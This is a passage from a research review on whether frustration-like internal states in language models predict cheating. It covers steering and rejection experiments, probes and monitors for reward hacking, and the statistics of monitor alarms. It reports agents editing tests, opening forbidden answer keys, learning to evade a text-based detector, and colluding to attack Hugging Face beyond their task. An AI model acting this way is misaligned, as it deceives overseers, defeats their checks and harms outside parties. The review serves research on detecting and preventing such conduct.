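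When they shrank the directions to natural size, the effect almost disappeared. They compared each effect with that of replacing the model's activations with the correct ones at the chosen layer and every later layer, which produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts in each model. The full-sized directions achieved 82% of that effect in Llama and 54% in Qwen, while the natural-sized ones achieved less than 2% in both. If the effect were proportional to the direction's size, the Qwen result would be about as expected, and the Llama result would be roughly half the expected effect.

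A natural state can matter a great deal even if a natural-sized change at a single layer has no visible effect. When Shih and colleagues inserted the correct activation at only one layer, that also had less than 2% of the effect, but continuing the replacement through all the later layers worked every time. Success with a large push doesn't show that the natural state matters, since the push may change the answer by a route the model does not normally use. Translating words is very different from deciding to edit a test, but the same uncertainty applies to task badness.

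Researchers could test the natural state more directly by stopping Qwen's runs a few turns before it usually cheats and continuing each one many times. They would lower task badness by two or three points at all the later layers in some copies, and make equally small changes along random directions in others. If the natural rise contributes to cheating, the first group should cheat less often, and the size of the gap would show how much the rise contributes. Detecting an effect of 3 to 6 percentage points would take far more runs than detecting the large effects in the existing experiments. If Qwen cheats in about 50% of runs, even a 6-point gap would require over a thousand runs in each group, by a standard calculation.

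## Repeated rejection and rule-breaking in Gemma 3

The steering experiments on Claude and Qwen edited the models' activations, often by far more than those activations change on their own. Jhaveri and colleagues instead produced a frustration-like state through conversation, by repeatedly rejecting the answers of Gemma 3 27B, a model unusually prone to writing as if distressed. They then gave it a chance to misbehave. It did so 65% of the time after seven rejections and 49% after seven neutral replies. Rejection clearly made misconduct more common, though frustration may not have been the reason.

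### Functional welfare and how to test for it

Jhaveri and colleagues call this state low functional welfare. Their definition combines the goal-tracking sense of the term from *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* with a broader sense from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, which covers behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being with clear moral status.

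Jhaveri and colleagues object that the goal-tracking sense does little to predict what a model will do next, since a model that registers failure might cheat, give up or become apprehensive. The broad sense includes things like conversational preferences, which reveal little about how a model handles a task. Their own definition therefore includes only welfare-like dispositions and behaviours that vary with the model's estimate of how it is doing. "Welfare-like" means sufficiently similar to the signs of high or low welfare in beings with moral status. The signs can include reasoning and activations as well as actions.

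This definition makes the state only as real as its usefulness in explaining behaviour. Critics of AI welfare research argue that developers can train the supposed signs of welfare up or down at will, so that measuring them reveals nothing. Jhaveri and colleagues respond with three tests:

- **Convergence:** separate indicators should move together when the state changes.
- **Projection:** the state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it.
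- **Identical histories:** a model trained to have a different state should still differ from the original when both continue the same conversation.

The last test applies only to trained versions of the model, which passed it. The rejection experiments are relevant to the convergence and projection tests, and Gemma passed each only in part.

### Producing frustration without steering

The researchers used four kinds of conversation. In one, Gemma attempted impossible puzzles and the user answered every attempt with "Still wrong. Think harder." In another, the user responded with the same rejection after Gemma answered ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, as Soligo and colleagues had done. In the adaptive setting, a second language model dismissed Gemma's work and kept changing its demands. In the crisis setting, the user was distressed but did not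 reject Gemma's responses.

Each setting had 12 test scenarios. Every scenario had a matched control conversation with the same task and the same structure of turns, but without the provocation. A judge model then scored the frustration in Gemma's final reply from 0 to 10:

| Setting | Rejections | Score after provocation | Score in control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible puzzles | 7 | 5.83 | 3.08 | 2.75 |
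| Ordinary requests | 4 | 4.58 | 0.33 | 4.25 |
| Adaptive | 7 | 3.17 | 1.00 | 2.17 |
| Crisis | 0 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

Rejection raised the frustration score most on ordinary requests, where the score rose in all 12 scenarios. The frustration on these requests cannot simply be a response to hard tasks. The puzzles produced the highest scores, but Gemma also sounded fairly frustrated in their control conversations, so the puzzles themselves may account for about half of the frustration it expressed on them.

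The researchers compared these scores with Gemma's questionnaire answers and with several readings of its activations. One reading used a welfare axis, which they rebuilt for Gemma from the earlier study of that name. That study trained models to move through a text maze where one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty, and the axis separates the activations that go with reward from those that go with penalty. The other readings used directions for frustration and desperation, which the researchers built from labelled conversations.

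All of these indicators moved towards distress, but they peaked in different settings. The judge's score, the welfare axis and the frustration reading changed most on ordinary requests. The questionnaire answers were most negative in the adaptive setting, and the desperation reading peaked in the crisis setting. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the indicators measure a family of related states, so they count the convergence test as only partly passed.

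The desperation result may partly reflect the user's state rather than Gemma's. The user in the crisis setting was desperate, while Gemma's own replies showed almost no frustration. In Claude, similar readings also respond to other people's emotions.

A single scale from good to bad may also not predict misconduct. Williams (2026) points out in *Do bots feel bad?* that in Anthropic's blackmail experiment, steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. If low welfare in general led to misconduct, steering towards "sad" should have made blackmail more common.

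### Rule-breaking after seven rejections

For the main experiment, Jhaveri and colleagues wrote 72 new scenarios and ran each one three times. Gemma received up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then had a chance to misbehave. Depending on the scenario, it could claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, use a tool to open a forbidden answer key, agree with a false statement, or quit.

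Gemma's misconduct rate was 49.2% after seven neutral replies and 64.7% after seven rejections, a difference of 15.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 20.0). Both groups had the same number of turns, so conversation length cannot explain the difference. But Gemma misbehaved about half the time even without rejection, so rejection does not explain most of its misconduct.

Almost all of the increase in misconduct came from reading the answer key, which rose by 38 points. In one run, Gemma wrote "I have exhausted all logical approaches" and said it would open the file. Rejection mainly led Gemma to look for the answer where it was not allowed to. If frustration had made Gemma generally less inclined to follow rules, false claims of success should also have become more common, and if it had made Gemma want to escape the task, quitting should have too.

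### What the internal readings predict

The researchers next tested whether the readings predicted misconduct among conversations with the same number of rejections. They used the readings from the reply just before each opportunity to misbehave. A frustration or desperation reading one standard deviation higher was associated with a 0.27 increase in the log-odds of misconduct.

That multiplies the odds by $e^{0.27}$, or about 1.31. If the chance of misconduct starts at 49.2%, the odds are 0.492 / 0.508, or 0.97, and the new chance is

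$$\frac{0.97 \times 1.31}{1 + 0.97 \times 1.31} \approx 0.56$$

So a difference of one standard deviation goes with a rise from 49% to about 56%. The association is modest, but the directions could not simply have been detecting the language of cheating, because the researchers built them from separate accounts of setbacks that contained no misconduct.

In a related comparison, seven rejections raised the frustration reading by 1.2 standard deviations and the desperation reading by 1.4. If the association were entirely causal and the standard deviations were comparable, a rise of that size in either reading would increase misconduct from 49% to between 57% and 59%. Misconduct actually rose to 65%, so even on this generous assumption, neither reading alone would account for much more than half of the effect of rejection. Adding the two would probably count the same change twice.

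The researchers did not decide to control for scenario type and model version until they were analysing the data, which weakens the analysis. They also did not adjust for how far a neutral conversation had progressed, so some of the association could reflect conversation length. The judge's frustration score did not predict misconduct, so Gemma's tone gave less warning of it than its activations did.

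The steering results did not support a causal role for desperation. Steering Gemma towards desperation slightly lowered misconduct, from 45.0% to 41.1%, and steering it in a random direction also lowered misconduct slightly. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, steering towards desperation had raised reward hacking from 5% to 70%.

Jhaveri and colleagues call their result weak evidence against a causal role because their pushes were small. A small push at one layer can fail to change behaviour even when the state as a whole affects it, as Shih and colleagues found with translation. A stronger test would increase the push until the desperation reading rose by as much as it does after seven rejections, and check that Gemma still wrote coherently.

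The effect of rejection also did not extend to arithmetic. The researchers gave Gemma partial solutions to school mathematics problems with a wrong step in them and recorded whether it corrected the mistake. It did so no less often after rejection, which makes it unlikely that rejection increased misconduct by making Gemma generally less competent. The researchers consider the projection test only partly passed because the state did not predict behaviour on this quite different task, the answer-key scenarios still involved rejection, and steering did not reproduce the effect.

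### Rejection as information

Rejection may also have a simpler effect, which is to give the model evidence that its honest methods do not work. A model that has received seven rejections has good reason to expect an eighth, and reading an answer key is a way to avoid it. This would explain why reading the key increased so much while agreeing with false statements, which does not help solve anything, did not. Gemma's remark that it had exhausted all logical approaches also describes its methods, whatever its tone.

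The best evidence against this explanation is that the readings predicted misconduct even among conversations with equal numbers of rejections, which they should not have done if only the number of rejections mattered. But the model's estimate of its chances on the next attempt can differ between two conversations with seven rejections each, and the readings may reflect that estimate. Williams warns that experiments of this kind often fail to separate a state that works like displeasure from a belief that a goal has not been met. The post *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* makes a similar point about the welfare axis, which tracks both whether the model is succeeding and how it reacts to failure.

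Other experiments show that information can have a large effect on its own. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), simulated users pressed eight models to accept a particular answer, which was wrong whenever the question had a known answer. The models gave in 15.0% of the time when users only repeated themselves, and slightly less often when users made emotional appeals. On the hardest logic puzzles, models gave in 35.5% of the time when they could not solve the puzzle and only 3.5% of the time when they could. Whether a model could check the claim mattered far more than the emotional tone of the request. However, Yang and colleagues did not measure the models' states, and plain repetition might itself produce something like frustration.

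In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, repeated failure and criticism raised cheating from 68% to 86% among the three models that cheated in the main experiment, while a threat of shutdown left it at 67%. A shutdown threat gives a model no information about whether honest work will succeed, so the difference fits the information account better than a general effect of distress. But this comparison was exploratory, and the planned test, which combined the two kinds of pressure, was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

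The agents in that study could also see that one test contradicted the specification, and they noted the conflict in their reasoning in nearly every run in which they cheated. They would therefore have learned little from repeated failure about whether an honest solution could pass. They may instead have inferred that the user cared more about passing the tests than about the specification. When the researchers added a sentence giving the specification priority and allowing the agent to leave the test failing, no agent cheated in any of the 280 runs, half of which included repeated failure. The sentence also included an instruction not to fit the code to the bad test, which could explain part of the effect.

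*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) tested how a very small Qwen model responded to several kinds of message on impossible coding tasks. When told that a shortcut was acceptable, the model used shortcut language in 11 of 20 runs, compared with three for urgency, two for a threat and none for shame. In some of those 11 runs, the model may just have been repeating the message, which contained phrases that Usman counted, such as "narrow shortcut". Only three of the 20 runs produced code that passed every visible test but failed some hidden ones.

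Researchers could test the information account by telling Gemma once, in a neutral message, that its usual methods cannot solve the puzzle. If it then opened the answer key as often as it does after seven rejections, frustration would not be needed to explain the increase. If it opened the key much less often, repeated rejection would have some effect beyond the information it provides.

### How far the result extends

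All of these results come from Gemma 3, which is an unusual model. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) steered seven open models towards positive or negative states while the models processed text about one of two meaningless "zones". They then switched the steering off and asked which zone the model preferred. In five of the models, the choice depended on the earlier steering even when the visible text was identical. Gemma 3 27B was one of the two without a robust effect. An induced state may therefore persist less in Gemma's hidden computations than in those of other models, and more of its effect may come through the words of the conversation.

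In *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, Dhoot and Shah found that the frustration of Google's next model, Gemma 4, also rose over repeated rejections but stayed well below Gemma 3's. When they rewrote Gemma 4's first six replies to sound more frustrated, its next replies were much calmer, whereas Gemma 3 continued in the same tone. They did not give Gemma 4 an answer key to open, so it is unknown whether a model that sounds calmer after rejection also breaks fewer rules.

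## Words, self-reports and internal readings as warning signs

A developer who wants to stop an agent before it cheats needs a warning sign that appears early enough to act on and seldom appears in honest runs. The agent's words are the easiest to check because developers already keep transcripts. Collecting questionnaire answers or activations takes more work, and only someone who can run the model has access to its activations.

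### Frustration in the model's words

Soligo and colleagues have tested expressed frustration most systematically. They gave nine models unsolvable number puzzles, factual questions and everyday requests, and rejected the answers between two and seven times. A judge model scored about 4,000 replies per model for frustration, from 0 to 10. A reply containing the phrase "deeply frustrated" gets a 3 or 4, and one that apologises in capitals while giving up gets a 7 or 8. The researchers counted 5 or more as high frustration.

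On the puzzles, Gemma 3 27B's average frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and over 70% of its eight-turn conversations showed high frustration. For models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, fewer than 1% did. On everyday requests, no model reached a frustration score of 5 before the third turn, so a test that stops after one or two answers would miss the effect.

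The models also differed in style. Gemma wrote about itself, using words such as "struggling" and "breath". Gemini 2.5 Flash apologised for its "frankly astounding inability" to solve a puzzle. One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's highest-scoring replies scored only 2, because it included the word "FORBIDDEN!" in the middle of calm arithmetic. GPT-5.2's replies were almost entirely technical.

Much of this difference comes from the later stages of training. Soligo and colleagues cut off frustrated replies by Gemma after 20 tokens, before any emotion appeared, and had several models continue from a paraphrase. The released version of Gemma showed high frustration in 6% of continuations, its base version, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant, in 2%, and the released versions of Qwen and OLMo in none. A score of 4 would therefore be unremarkable in Gemma but very unusual in most other models,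 so a monitor would need a separate threshold for each model.

The scores are also a poor guide to which models cheat. GPT-5.2 showed almost no frustration, but the earlier GPT-5 cheated on most of ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks. Soligo and colleagues gave their models no opportunity to cheat, so their results cannot show whether frustrated words come before misconduct. The closest they saw to misconduct was a refusal by Gemini Flash, which announced that it would stop responding to messages such as "Wrong". It was already giving up by then, so the announcement came too late to be a warning.

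Calm words are not reliable either. When Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation, the model sometimes cheated while still writing calmly. Training on 280 pairs of replies cut Gemma's high-frustration replies from 35% to 0.3%. After such training, a low frustration score could mean that the model is in a different state or only that it writes differently. Soligo and colleagues worry that a more capable model could learn to hide such states and still act on them. They advise particular caution about training emotion out of a model's written reasoning, where it may be a useful signal.

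### What agents wrote during the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a computer-security benchmark. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so their transcripts are a natural place to look for frustration.

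Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, mostly describe excitement. Agents wrote things like "OH MY GOD!" when they discovered the others. They also mention frustration, which arose when agents got in each other's way.

The agents revealed more about their intentions. They often wrote that their actions were outside the task, and some questioned whether they were ethical, but this seldom stopped them. One noted that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A monitor looking for such statements would probably have found more warning signs than one looking for distress.

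None of this tests whether the agents' emotional language had any effect. Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the shared message board, and over 90% of those active during the main part of the attack took part in it, so there was almost no comparison group. In their survey of the evidence, Jhaveri and colleagues list the incident as showing welfare-like states in words only, with no demonstrated effect on behaviour.

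### Asking the model

One advantage of a questionnaire over a transcript is that a researcher can choose when to ask. A monitor could put the questions to a copy of the conversation, as Jhaveri and colleagues did, to check an agent just before a risky step without disturbing its work.

But questionnaire answers are still text, and developers can train them. Jhaveri and colleagues trained some versions of Gemma to report that they were doing well and others, as a control, to report distress. A questionnaire would reveal little about a model trained this way. Jhaveri and colleagues also cite work by Martorell and Bianchi in which self-reports tracked internal readings in some models but only weakly in Gemma 3.

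### From a reading to an alarm

Internal readings of a state can give warning before a model cheats. In Qwen3.6-27B, the task badness reading separated cheating runs from honest failures about five turns before the first edit to a test. Its usefulness as a warning depends on how many honest runs would also trigger the alarm.

A monitor turns a reading into an alarm by setting a threshold. A low threshold catches more cheating runs and also flags more honest ones. The AUROC, the chance that a random cheating run outscores a random honest one, summarises this trade-off over all possible thresholds. Ties count as half:

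$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{cheat}} > s_{\text{honest}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{cheat}} = s_{\text{honest}})$$

A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The rise in Qwen's task badness scored 0.77. If the values for honest and cheating runs follow bell curves of the same width, the centres of the curves are about 1.05 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 20% of honest runs would then catch about 58% of cheating ones.

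Suppose a company uses this signal on 10,000 runs and 1% of them cheat. The monitor catches 60 of the 100 cheating runs and flags 1,980 of the 9,900 honest ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 100}{0.6 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 9{,}900} = \frac{60}{2{,}040} \approx 2.9\%$$

The same monitor would be right 75% of the time in an experiment with equal numbers of cheating and honest runs, like the one on Qwen. Its alarms become unreliable because cheating is rare in ordinary use. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. On the same bell-curve assumption, a monitor that flagged only 1% of honest runs would catch about 10 cheating runs and raise 99 false alarms.

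The example may be too pessimistic, because the honest runs in the comparison had all failed. Qwen's readings were much lower on tasks it could solve, and most ordinary runs may be more like those. If a fifth of honest runs failed and the successful ones never triggered the alarm, false alarms would fall from 1,980 to 396.

But live monitoring is also harder than the analysis by Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, who knew when each cheat happened and could line up the readings around it. A monitor has to check every turn, and each check can raise a false alarm. If the chance were 1% per turn and the turns were independent, an honest run of 60 turns would have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. Readings on neighbouring turns are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still grow with the length of the run.

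The value of such a monitor depends on what happens after an alarm. Pausing the agent would interrupt 33 honest runs for every cheating one. Sending the flagged runs to a second model would be more reasonable, since that model would find up to 60% of the cheating by reading about a fifth of all runs.

The readings in Gemma 3 would be a much weaker warning sign. If they follow bell curves, their modest link with misconduct corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.58. A threshold that flagged 20% of honest conversations would catch only about 28% of those with misconduct. The readings were still more useful than the judge's frustration score, which did not predict misconduct at all.

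### Why a rise can be more informative than a level

No fixed level of task badness marked a cheat in Qwen. One likely reason is that runs start from different baselines. An agent repairing a corrupted database may have a high reading from its first turn simply because the task description is about damage. The reading $r$ for run $i$ at turn $t$ can be written as

$$r_{it} = b_i + s_{it} + e_{it}$$

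where $b_i$ is the run's baseline, $s_{it}$ is the state of interest and $e_{it}$ is noise. Subtracting a reading from $k$ turns earlier removes the baseline:

$$r_{it} - r_{i,t-k} = (s_{it} - s_{i,t-k}) + (e_{it} - e_{i,t-k})$$

The drawback is that the difference contains the noise from two readings. If that noise is independent from turn to turn, measuring the rise gives a clearer signal only when baselines vary more between runs than noise makes readings vary within a run. Averaging several turns at each end, as Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues did, reduces the noise.

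Watching for a rise in the reading doesn't work if the reading is high from the start, as it was in GPT-OSS-20B's failing runs. An agent that takes over a half-failed job from another agent might also have no early, untroubled turns to compare against.

The timing also depends on the task. On ImpossibleBench, Gemma-4-31B's cheating runs differed from its honest failures before the model first edited a test, but on CheatBench they differed only at the moment of cheating, which is too late for a warning.

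### Probes trained on cheating

A monitor can look for cheating itself rather than for a state that might lead to it. Researchers can train a probe for this on activations from runs labelled as honest or cheating. Jiang, Li and colleagues did this in *HACKTRACE* (2026) with Qwen3-8B, a small model that had up to three turns to solve each programming problem. They are a different group from the one that wrote *The Value Axis*.

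A judge model labelled each run by whether the final code or tests contained a shortcut. The researchers trained their probes on runs from 375 problems and tested them on 315 others. They compared cheating and honest runs on the same problem, so a probe could not score well just by recognising problems that invite cheating. They also applied the probes to unfinished turns. The table gives the AUROC for their main activation-only probe:

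| Share of the final turn read | All problems | Agent could edit the tests | Tests were read-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| 25% | 0.833 | 0.896 | 0.716 |
| 50% | 0.917 | 0.940 | 0.873 |
| 75% | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| 100% | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |

By the end of the turn, the probe was far more accurate than the task-badness reading in Qwen3.6-27B, although the models and tasks differ too much for a close comparison. But by then the agent had finished writing the cheat. The early figures don't establish that the probe can give advance warning either, because the researchers did not measure when each shortcut began, and the activations also reflect earlier turns, which may already have contained a shortcut.

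A monitor using the probe could still stop a cheat from taking effect by blocking the agent's code after it is written but before anything runs it. Task badness might give several turns' notice, though with many more false alarms, and could help decide which runs to examine more closely.

Most of these runs used prompts with the instruction to pass the tests "by any means necessary", so Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with neutral prompts. With read-only tests, the agent cheated in only 37 of 4,000 runs (0.9%). With its threshold set on the earlier data, the main probe caught 73% of those cheats and flagged 0.1% of the honest runs. At those rates, 10,000 runs with 1% cheating would produce 73 true alarms and about 10 false ones. These rates are rough because there were only 37 cheats to test on.

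The probe was less precise when the agent could edit the tests. It caught 82% of the cheating runs but flagged 3.0% of the honest ones. If 1% of 10,000 runs cheated, it would raise 82 true alarms and 297 false ones. Almost all of the honest runs that the probes flagged had produced wrong solutions. Honest failures are therefore a problem for probes trained on cheating as well as for readings of task badness.

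A detector's accuracy also depends on how its training examples are labelled. When Jiang and colleagues trained detectors only on cheats that had succeeded, the detectors' AUROC for recognising attempts fell to between 0.13 and 0.65 where the agent could edit the tests. Most scored below 0.5, so they tended to rate attempted cheats as less suspicious than honest work. Training on all attempts raised the AUROC to between 0.96 and 0.998.

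Jiang and colleagues also tested a probe that uses a self-report. They added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" to the finished work, supplied the answer "Yes" themselves, and applied the probe to the model's activations at that point. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.99, compared with 0.785 when they prompted the same model to judge the work. The model's activations evidently contained information about the cheating that was missing from its verdict.

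*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a monitor to distinguish the activations of a model trained to cheat from those of a harmless version, then tests it on models trained on mixtures of cheating and ordinary examples. Because the monitor's training labels identify which version produced the text, it might learn to recognise the model trained to cheat rather than the cheating itself.

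*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) detects reward hacking with a direction built like the emotion directions. The paper reports that methods developed on coding tasks also reduced reward hacking in ordinary-language tasks. The system steers the model only when the reading crosses a threshold, so a false alarm causes a small adjustment and does not stop the agent.

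Some signs that precede cheating may have nothing to do with emotion. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes probes for whether a model represents a solution as correct, whether it expects the solution to score well, and whether it is reasoning about an exploit. A model that expects a wrong solution to pass has found an opportunity to cheat, whether or not it is in a frustration-like state. Measuring that expectation alongside task badness could show whether the frustration-like state improves predictions of cheating.

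### An objection to the indicators

*Position* (Xiao, Dai et al., 2026) argues that measures of AI welfare are unreliable in principle, but leaves open whether AI systems could have welfare. One objection is that developers shape both a model and its supposed signs of welfare. Another is that nothing outside the measurements can reveal a mistake. A model that lacks an ability eventually fails at some real task, but no comparable failure shows that a welfare score was wrong. The paper also warns against using such scores to decide whether to release a model.

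Jhaveri and colleagues reply that a functional state only has to help explain and predict what the model does. They accept that developers can influence the signs. If training removes one sign without changing the rest of the model's behaviour, they argue, there was never much of a state to measure, but if the signs and the behaviour all change together, training has changed the state.

This reply deals with the lack of an outside check when a reading is used as a warning sign, because the reading can be compared with records of whether an agent edited a test or opened a forbidden file. A reading that doesn't predict such acts has failed as a warning, whatever it is called. The reply doesn't show that the reading measures welfare in any richer sense, but monitoring doesn't require that.

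Training remains a practical problem because a sign that predicts misconduct in one model may stop working in the next. Jiang and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model with a penalty from a detector that used only the words in the model's code and tests. By step 240, the detector's AUROC had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14. The model was cheating in 46% of its passing runs, mostly without the comments that had previously revealed the cheating. An activation probe that was not used in the training still flagged 96% of those cheats.

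Activation probes also stayed accurate when Jiang and colleagues used them as a strong penalty in training, but the longest training runs lasted only 360 steps, and nobody deliberately tried to defeat the probes. A cautious developer would keep some indicators out of training and check them against recorded misconduct in each new model. This checking takes more runs as models improve. Collecting 100 cheats would take nearly 11,000 runs at the rate Jiang and colleagues found with neutral prompts and read-only tests.

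## Separating affect from task difficulty

A correlation between a frustration-like state and cheating is difficult to interpret because hard tasks produce failures, which may cause both the state and the cheating. The two would then occur together even if the state had no effect on what an agent does.

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs on easy tasks and 100 on hard ones. It enters a high-frustration state in 10 of the easy runs and 90 of the hard ones. Whatever its state, it cheats 10% of the time on easy tasks and 60% of the time on hard ones.

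| Tasks | High-state runs | Cheats among them | Low-state runs | Cheats among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| Hard | 90 | 54 | 10 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 55 | 100 | 15 |

A researcher who pooled the runs would find cheating in 55% of the high-state runs and 15% of the low-state ones, even though the state has no effect on cheating. Comparing runs of equal difficulty removes this false correlation, but only if difficulty varies little within each group. If the "hard" group mixes hard tasks with nearly impossible ones, a smaller false correlation will remain within it.

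### Difficulty, knowledge of failure and the response to it

Experiments on frustration often fail to separate task difficulty, perceived failure, and affect-like responses. Difficulty depends on the task and the agent's abilities, and the agent may be unaware of it. Perceived failure is the agent's own estimate that the work is going badly, which can be wrong. An affect-like response is a reaction that goes beyond what that estimate warrants. *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* gives two examples of such overreactions, refusing harmless requests and losing confidence whether or not an answer is correct.

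Some of the agents already described had one of these without another. Under the strongest steering against task badness, Qwen often believed it had passed an impossible task that it was failing. Gemma 3's answers to ordinary requests were rejected, so it had reason to think it was failing at something easy. Claude Opus 5.5 recognized that its tests contradicted each other and reported this without cheating.

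In people, too, feelings don't always match progress. Williams points out that a cool-headed chess player can watch their position worsen without much displeasure, and that people often become more anxious as they get closer to a goal. An internal signal that a task is going badly is therefore weak evidence of anything like distress.

### The same task with different feedback

Giving an agent the same task after different experiences holds difficulty constant. The rejection experiment on Gemma compared rejections with matched neutral replies, and misconduct was 15.5 percentage points higher after rejection, a gap that difficulty cannot explain. But the agent also learns from a rejection that its method has failed, so the experiment cannot separate the influence of that knowledge from the influence of affect.

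*Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models* (Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared experiencing a failure with hearing about one. Agents played tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, where four in a row wins. An agent earned 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or loss. It could cheat by tampering with the game, or it could buy a hint showing the best move. Before the official game it played a practice game, and the researchers varied whether it won or lost.

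Both OpenAI models in this experiment, o3 and GPT-5, cheated more after losing the practice game than after winning it. The researchers then skipped the practice game and told the models that they had won or lost it. For o3, the reported result made no significant difference to cheating. GPT-5 still cheated more when told that it had lost, but the difference was smaller than when it had played the game.

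Frustration would produce this pattern, since losing should be more frustrating than reading about a loss. But playing through a loss also gives the agent better evidence of its opponent's strength, because it leaves a record of failed moves. A sentence in the prompt may do little to change the agent's view of its opponent. Kroiz and colleagues interpret the result in terms of perceived difficulty. Losing also increased hint purchases more than it increased cheating, so the models were looking for any help, including help the rules allowed.

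*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) found a similar gap between experience and description in a setting where frustration is an unlikely cause. Of agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem, 70% cheated on a new one in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had no such record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. The full conversation raised the cheating rate far more than the notes did, although the agents had seen cheating succeed and so had no obvious cause for distress. The gap in o3 could have the same source.

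### Resampling from a point in a run

Kroiz and colleagues also used resampling, which works on closed models because it requires no access to activations. The researcher stops a finished run at some step and lets the model continue from there many times. Comparing continuations from just before and just after an action shows how much that action changed the outcome:

$$I_i = \mathbb{E}[m \mid x, A_0, \dots, A_i] - \mathbb{E}[m \mid x, A_0, \dots, A_{i-1}]$$

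Here $x$ is the prompt, $A_0$ to $A_i$ are the agent's actions so far, and $m$ measures the outcome. For $m$, the researchers took the runs that either bought a hint or cheated and used the share that bought a hint. Both sets of continuations have the same task and earlier history, so neither the task nor the history can explain a difference between them.

In the o3 runs that ended in cheating, the most influential action was an attempt to read the source code of the opponent or the hint system. The attempt failed with an error and revealed nothing useful, but o3 was more likely to cheat afterwards. In the runs that ended with a hint, the most influential action was going straight to the practice game. In one run, this raised the share of hints from about 0.5 to about 0.8.

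Cheating after a blocked attempt is consistent with frustration, but this analysis can't isolate the cause because it groups each action with the reasoning that came with it. In one case, o3 had already written that it would prefer to avoid hints in order to maximize its score. The wish for a higher score, the habit of looking for a way around the game, or the error message could each have led to the cheating. Resampling individual sentences of the reasoning could separate these causes, but OpenAI provides only summaries.

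The estimates are also rough. With 20 continuations on each side, the standard error of a difference between two proportions can reach

$$\sqrt{2 \times \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.16$$

or 16 percentage points, and somewhat more here because runs with neither a hint nor a cheat drop out of the measure. The researchers resampled four o3 runs and found the same branching point in all of them, which makes chance a less likely explanation. They found no such point in GPT-5. They also labelled how hopeless GPT-5 seemed about winning at each step, and this did not distinguish the runs that ended in cheating from the others.

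Another experiment kept the opponent and board the same but increased the number of points deducted for a hint. As the deduction grew, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gradually used fewer hints relative to how often they cheated. When a hint took away 11 points, which would leave even a winner with a negative score, they almost never used one. Cheating can therefore become more attractive because the honest alternative loses more points, even when the game is no harder. A larger deduction might conceivably frustrate a model too, but a comparison of the points each option would gain or lose predicts the gradual change without assuming frustration.

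### Cheating and honest runs on one task

Comparing runs where an agent cheated with runs where it failed honestly on the same task controls for differences in difficulty between tasks. Using this comparison, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that task badness rises in Qwen before the model edits a test.

The runs can still differ in difficulty. An agent that makes a poor early decision has a harder job from then on. That decision could lead to more failures, a higher reading and more cheating, even if the reading itself has no effect on cheating. Matching the runs by turn number doesn't solve this, because two agents at turn 45 may have very different amounts of broken code to repair.

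The researchers split the task-badness direction into an emotional part and a remainder, and tested how well the rise in each distinguished cheating runs from honest ones. The AUROC was 0.80 for the emotional part, 0.75 for the remainder and 0.77 for the whole direction. With 48 runs in each group, the standard error of each figure is about 0.05 by a standard formula, so these differences are too small to show which part matters more.

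Readings along the remorse, guilt and shame directions also rose before the cheat, with AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.74. People feel frustrated when a task goes badly, but they usually feel guilty about something they have done or are thinking of doing. Qwen may already have been considering the forbidden edit in its reasoning, and these readings may have responded to that plan. Shame could equally be a response to repeated failure, so the readings don't show which explanation is correct.

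### Steering with rival directions

The sharpest test available comes from the same study. On the first astropy task, where unsteered Qwen cheated in 97% of runs, the researchers subtracted several directions at the same dose, 25% of the activation's length:

| Direction subtracted | Runs with a cheat | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | About 97% | About 0 |
| Nostalgia | 83% | 14 |
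| Task impossibility | 80% | 17 |
| Hard but progressing | 77% | 20 |
| Desperation | 64% | 33 |
| Task badness | 39% | 58 |
| Task component of task badness | 70% | 27 |
| Mood component of task badness | 33% | 64 |

The "hard but progressing" direction comes from stories in which attempts often fail but each failure narrows the problem down. It represents difficulty without the sense of being stuck. Subtracting this direction or the one for impossibility reduced cheating only slightly more than subtracting nostalgia, an emotion unrelated to the task. This suggests that cheating did not depend mainly on how hard the model represented the task as being. Subtracting desperation reduced cheating more, and subtracting task badness reduced it more still. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between those two.

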